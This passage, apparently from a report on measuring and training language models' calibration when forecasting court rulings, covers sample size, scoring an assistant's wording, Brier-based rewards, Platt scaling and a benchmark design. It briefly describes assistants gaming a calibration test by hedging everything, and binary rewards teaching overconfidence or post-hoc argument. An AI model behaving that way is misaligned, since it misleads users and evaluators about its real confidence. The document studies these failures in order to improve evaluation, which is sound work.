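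**The choice of cases.** A backtest can include only cases that have ended. A set of lawsuits filed in 2024 and finished by 2026 leaves out the slow ones, which Lera and colleagues found harder to predict from the start. The set also can't test predictions about whether a case will end by 2026, because every case in it did.

### How many cases are enough

With n independent cases and a true accuracy of p, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in measured accuracy, is

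standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 56 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.16 ÷ 56), or about 5 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

Suppose an assistant says "80%" every time and is right only 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the assistant is in fact calibrated, a tester needs

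n = ((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7))² = 137

cases, or more than two Supreme Court terms. All 137 must be cases that the assistant rated at 80%. If only one forecast in five is at that level, the tester needs 685 cases, which would take the Supreme Court about twelve years.

Even this is optimistic, because cases in the same term share a political climate and so are not independent. A forecaster who misjudges that climate will make the same mistake in several cases. A standard correction is

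effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between the errors in any two cases of the term. With 56 cases and a correlation of only 0.02 (an invented figure), the term is worth about 27 independent cases, and the standard error rises from 5 points to almost 8. Counting votes doesn't solve the problem. Stiglitz's test covered 501 votes, but up to nine of them came from each case.

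When rulings share a cause, a model can also score well by gambling on that cause. A model that assumes the Court will side with the president all year will score very well in some years and very badly in others. If a tester compares twenty models on a single term, the winner may just have made a lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, which for the Supreme Court means several terms.

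Lower courts can supply enough cases much faster. Lera and colleagues tested their model on 20,545 lawsuits, enough to bring the standard error of an overall accuracy below half a percentage point if the cases were independent. The lawsuits contained 143,444 documents, each with its own forecast, but a tester should count lawsuits because all the forecasts in one lawsuit have the same outcome. Testers also need to establish how each case ended, and they should read a random sample of the files because Lera and colleagues warn that the courts' own outcome codes are often wrong. Good calibration on contract disputes in trial courts would not prove good calibration on constitutional cases, so testers should report results for each kind of court separately.

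### Scoring the words

A test that scores only the number can miss a misleading reply. If an assistant records "70%" but tells the user "you have a very strong case", the user has received a different forecast from the one being scored.

An easy way to score wording is to assign a probability range to each phrase on a list before the test. If "probably" means 55–80%, then 55–80% of the events the assistant called probable should happen. This method scores only the listed phrases and ignores the rest of the reply.

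A better way is to hide the numbers and have several people who don't know the outcome estimate the probability that the assistant meant. The tester then scores their estimates as forecasts. If the assistant's own number is right on average, the wording adds this much to the Brier score:

cost of wording = (readers' average − assistant's number)² + variance of the readers' estimates

Suppose the number is 70% and five readers guess 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. Their average is 85%, so the first term is 0.15², or 0.0225. Their disagreement, the second term, adds 0.005. The expected score rises from 0.21 to about 0.24, nearly the 0.25 that a refusal would get. A developer can also use the formula to see what to fix, since the wording is too strong or too weak if the first term is large and vague if the second is.

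Some assistants might respond to a test of their stated confidence by hedging everything. Suppose a court reverses 70 of 100 appeals. One assistant says "probably reversed" for every appeal, which readers take to mean 70%. Another uses wording that readers take to mean 90% for 50 of the appeals, of which 45 are reversed, and 50% for the other 50, of which 25 are reversed. Both assistants are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.17, where lower is better. The first also scores 0.5 on discrimination, which is no better than chance.

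Calibration error should therefore never decide a test on its own, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports it without using it to rank methods. It can even favour the less useful forecaster. In an example from Paleka and colleagues about a papal election, a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives five front-runners 10% each and the others 0.5% each looks worse calibrated when one of the five wins, but that forecast is far more informative and has a better Brier score.

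### Training a model to state better probabilities

Developers can also use these scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes it more likely to give answers like those that received a high reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model gains nothing by stating doubt, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will become overconfident.

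One remedy is to use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating its true belief. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The model gave a probability for an event that had already resolved, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score.

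*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to models that give an answer and a confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing. A model that has a chance r of being right, and honestly states r as its confidence, earns r − r(1 − r) = r² on average. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence honestly.

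These methods work on general questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several scoring rules as training rewards and tested the trained models on 965 new questions. Every trained version had a lower Brier score and lower calibration error than the original model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that one 14-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. The survey also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to argue for whatever happened.

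A developer can also correct the probabilities after training. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to a set of past forecasts and outcomes:

adjusted log-odds = a × log-odds(stated probability) + b

Platt scaling with a at 0.5 and b at 0 changes a stated 95% to 81%. In the study of cancer trials, DeepSeek answered 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and had a Brier score of 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from using the base rate alone. Platt scaling lowered DeepSeek's score to 0.148. The correction normally keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't help a model that fails to tell strong appeals from weak ones.

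Nobody seems to have shown that these gains carry over to court rulings, and they may not, because the models trained in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* gave low probabilities more often than the original model did. This tendency helps on forecasting sites if most questions there resolve "no", as 83% of the outcomes that Zhang and Stadie planted did. It would hurt on the question "Will the Supreme Court overturn this judgment?", where the answer is usually yes. A tester can check for this tendency by also asking whether the judgment will survive.

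Platt scaling is the easiest of these methods to adapt to law, because a developer can fit its two numbers directly to rulings. A single Supreme Court term is a small sample even for fitting two numbers. Stiglitz tried Platt scaling but reported the unadjusted probabilities. A developer with a few hundred lower-court forecasts could fit the correction on the earlier cases and check it on the later ones.

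### A benchmark of pending cases

Existing benchmarks each have some of the features needed to test confidence about pending rulings. ForecastBench uses questions about events that are still unresolved, but an early version had 6,402 questions in nine categories, none of which was law, and over half were about security and defence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, another live benchmark, which compares models with market prices. The best models matched the market's Brier score and were better calibrated, but few pending cases have a market to compare with.

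*Hindcast* (2026) replays closed markets with a frozen archive of web pages, which prevents updated pages from revealing the outcome but doesn't prevent a model's training data from doing so. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without giving them any documents, whereas a lawyer would start with the briefs. Among the legal tests, Stillwell and Harrington included every argued case from a single term, while Lera and colleagues had many cases but tested a statistical model on finished lawsuits. None of these studies appears to score the reply that a user would read.

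The benchmark below would fill those gaps. Its size is based on the 685 cases needed to check forecasts of 80%, doubled to allow for cases that share a court or a year.

| Part | Specification |
| --- | --- |
| Cases | About 1,400 pending rulings a year, drawn at random from trial and appeal courts in several countries, plus every case argued in the US Supreme Court |
| Questions | The disposition, the legal ground and what the winner gets, each with a deadline and a "no ruling" option |
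| Forecast dates | After the first filing, after the main briefs and after any oral argument, with separate scores for each |
| Information | One version with a fixed case file and one with live web search |
| Answers | A probability for every outcome and a reply to a layperson, from at least five runs |
| Comparisons | The base rate from earlier years, and a market price where one exists |
| Scores | Brier score, discrimination and calibration, for both the numbers and the readers' estimates, with margins of error that allow for related cases |
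| Record | All forecasts published before the rulings, with settled, dismissed and unanswered cases kept in the results |
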